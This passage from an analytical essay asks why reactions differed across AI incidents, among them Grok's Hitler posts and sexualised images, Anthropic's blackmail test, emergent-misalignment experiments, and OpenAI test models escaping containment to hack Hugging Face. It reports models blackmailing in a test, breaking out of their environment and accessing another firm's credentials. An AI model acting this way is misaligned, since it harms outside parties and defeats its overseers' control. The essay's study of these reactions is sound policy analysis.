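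The press can therefore take an interest in behaviour that the public never encounters. The blackmail test is an imperfect counterexample, because the tested model went on sale that month and readers could wonder whether the assistant on their own computer might do the same. The copies of GPT-4o that Betley's group fine-tuned never went on sale. But there seems to have been no official response to the blackmail test, and the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a contract two months later. Musk was among those who expressed alarm, according to the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), about six weeks before Grok praised Hitler.

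The Hugging Face incident is a more serious problem for the strict version of the deployment explanation. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal testing. They accessed internal data and credentials, though according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) they stole no customer data. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release, and deactivated it.

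The reaction was strong, and much of it came from officials. By the next day, policymakers were worrying about models breaking out of their test environments, and the incident had renewed calls for regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, first reported in Solender and Curi's *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that the company had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). ABC News' *Senators from both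 parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate inquiries from both parties, whereas Congress had responded to Grok's Hitler posts with two letters.

So a model that the public never used can cause an official reaction at least as strong as the one to Grok. The case is an imperfect comparison for emergent misalignment, because breaking into a company's systems is a different kind of wrong from praising Nazis, and Washington was more worried about AI in 2026 than it had been a year earlier. But it shows that a model can harm outsiders before its maker offers it to them, as Hugging Face found. The insecure-code model was neither deployed nor harmful to outsiders, so it is hard to say whether deployment or harm to outsiders would have alarmed a senator.

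### Musk, and what reporters choose to cover

Musk's fame is the rival explanation with the most visible evidence. Of the 34 headlines about the Hitler posts in the AI Incident Database, 28 name Musk. The press was also covering Grok before it praised Hitler. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) lists more than ten outlets, including TechCrunch, *The Verge* and *The Telegraph*, that reported on 6 or 7 July what the "improved" chatbot was writing about Democrats or Jewish film executives. Others, from Breitbart to the *Daily Beast*, ran stories on Grok blaming Donald Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, a reply that contained no hatred of anyone. A similar reply from Gemini would probably not have drawn as much coverage.

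Research on news values predicts this. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge studied how Norwegian newspapers had covered three foreign crises. They proposed that events are more likely to become news if they are unexpected, negative and easy to understand, if they involve famous people, and if the subject is already in the news. Grok's posts had all of these qualities. The experiments were unexpected and negative, but a reader needed an explanation of fine-tuning to see why they mattered, and nobody famous was involved. Gab's chatbot was unsurprising. The blackmail test was easy to understand, since most people know what blackmail is.

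The few studies of AI failures support this. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the failures most likely to enter such records as sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and harmful to vocal, English-speaking individuals. Its example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and whose maker issues a statement. This could describe Grok in July, but because such failures are the most likely to be recorded, these archives will always make cases like Grok look typical.

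It is harder to judge how much of the official reaction was due to Musk. Many officials plainly had him in mind, and some of the questions from Congress were about his influence. But officials responded much more strongly to the sexualised images, and only 14 of the 29 headlines about those images in the database name Musk. The sample is too haphazard to prove anything, but it gives no sign that officials acted more firmly when Musk was more prominent in the story. The press had also given heavy coverage to an earlier Nazi chatbot, Tay, without Musk's involvement.

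Grok's record and its content worsened together, so their effects are difficult to separate. Reporters in July were quick to mention earlier failures, and PolitiFact listed one from February as well as those from May. In the February case, an xAI engineer had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. That had nothing to do with Jews, but it raised the question of whether anyone at xAI was in control, which was also the main subject of the senators' letter. The speed of the French response in November suggests that a bad record did matter, but a record can't explain the whole difference from the experiments, since Tay had none.

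### Victims, culprits and artificial tests

Real victims seem to have mattered more to officials than to the press. The fastest legal action in July 2025 concerned insults to one man, President Erdoğan. The sexualised images had thousands of identifiable victims, and some sued, including a British member of parliament and the mother of one of Musk's children. Hugging Face was also an identifiable victim. Yet newspapers treated the blackmail of a fictional engineer as a major story.

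The artificial setup of the insecure-code experiments doesn't seem to explain why people reacted to them with so little concern. Anthropic set up its blackmail test at least as elaborately, and that test was widely covered in the news. In the Hugging Face case, Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and experts told the magazine that this was far from the worst kind of misbehaviour they feared. Senators still investigated. An artificial setting seems to reassure officials only when the consequences stay inside it.

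Grok also differs from the experiments in that people had someone to blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies in which people judged sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. If this carries over to chatbots, a model's praise of Hitler should cause less anger than a person's, unless people can see a human motive behind it. They could in Grok's case, since Musk had publicly promised to change a chatbot he thought too left-wing, whereas Betley's group wanted to warn people. Nobody has tested this theory on Grok, and hiring decisions are very different from hate speech, but it fits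 both events. It also explains why Microsoft, which apologised at once and had no apparent motive, faced a milder reaction than xAI.

The last rival explanation is that Grok's posts were public and easy to screenshot, and its undressing images allow a partial test of this. When X restricted the undressing tool in January 2026, Grok's separate app still worked, and *Wired* found that the less visible website and app were producing far more graphic material than anything on X. Yet the outcry had begun over what Grok posted in public replies, and the company first applied limits there. "Deployment at scale" usually implies visibility, but a product can have millions of users while its output stays mostly out of public view, as with most private chatbots. Had Grok praised Hitler only in private conversations, users would have had to share the evidence themselves, and others could have doubted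 it.

### The press, governments and customers

Deployment at scale explains the reactions of the press and public least well. Reporters covered the insecure-code models, the fictional blackmail and Tay, though the number of people who had used them varied widely. Public use probably increased coverage of Grok, and it kept the story going because users could produce new examples all afternoon and the company had to respond. But a story about a laboratory model can also get a lot of coverage if readers understand it at once and connect it with a company they know. The emergent misalignment finding had neither advantage, which explains much of its modest coverage.

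Governments do need more than a shocking sentence to act, though what they need varies. The European Commission and the French prosecutors could act only on a public service or a public statement, so for them the deployment premise is true almost by definition and less informative than it sounds. It does not explain why the Commission acted faster on the images than on the Hitler posts. Legislators have more freedom. Hawley's investigation of OpenAI did not depend on a user base, and nothing prevented a senator from writing to the company about the insecure-code results.

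Political scientists have a theory of why legislators so often wait. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for something sudden and fairly rare that does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such events push a subject up the political agenda, particularly where organised groups are ready to make use of them. Grok's posts fit this description well, and the Anti-Defamation League was ready to make use of them. The images and the Hugging Face break-in also fit well, although the break-in harmed one company. The experiments fit poorly because officials who knew of them had mostly heard through specialists, the harm was hypothetical, and no large organisation existed to campaign about it.

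The press also influences governments, so their reactions are not independent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes the news media as agenda setters on AI, and notes that coverage of AI's risks varies by country and with a newspaper's politics. Part of the official response to Grok must therefore have been a response to headlines, which featured Musk's name prominently. But coverage alone was not enough, since no official is known to have acted on Berg and Rosenblatt's newspaper article.

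Deployment explains the commercial difference almost by definition, because customers can refuse only a product that is on sale. It is more useful to compare Grok with other products that behaved badly. Deployment predicts little in that comparison, since the blackmail story does not seem to have cost Anthropic business.

Among AI developers, the emergent misalignment findings had the greater effect. Anthropic adjusted its training after studying emergent misalignment, but no competitor of xAI is known to have changed anything because of Grok's posts. Other laboratories could repeat the emergent misalignment experiments, but xAI had published too little for anyone to reproduce Grok's failure.
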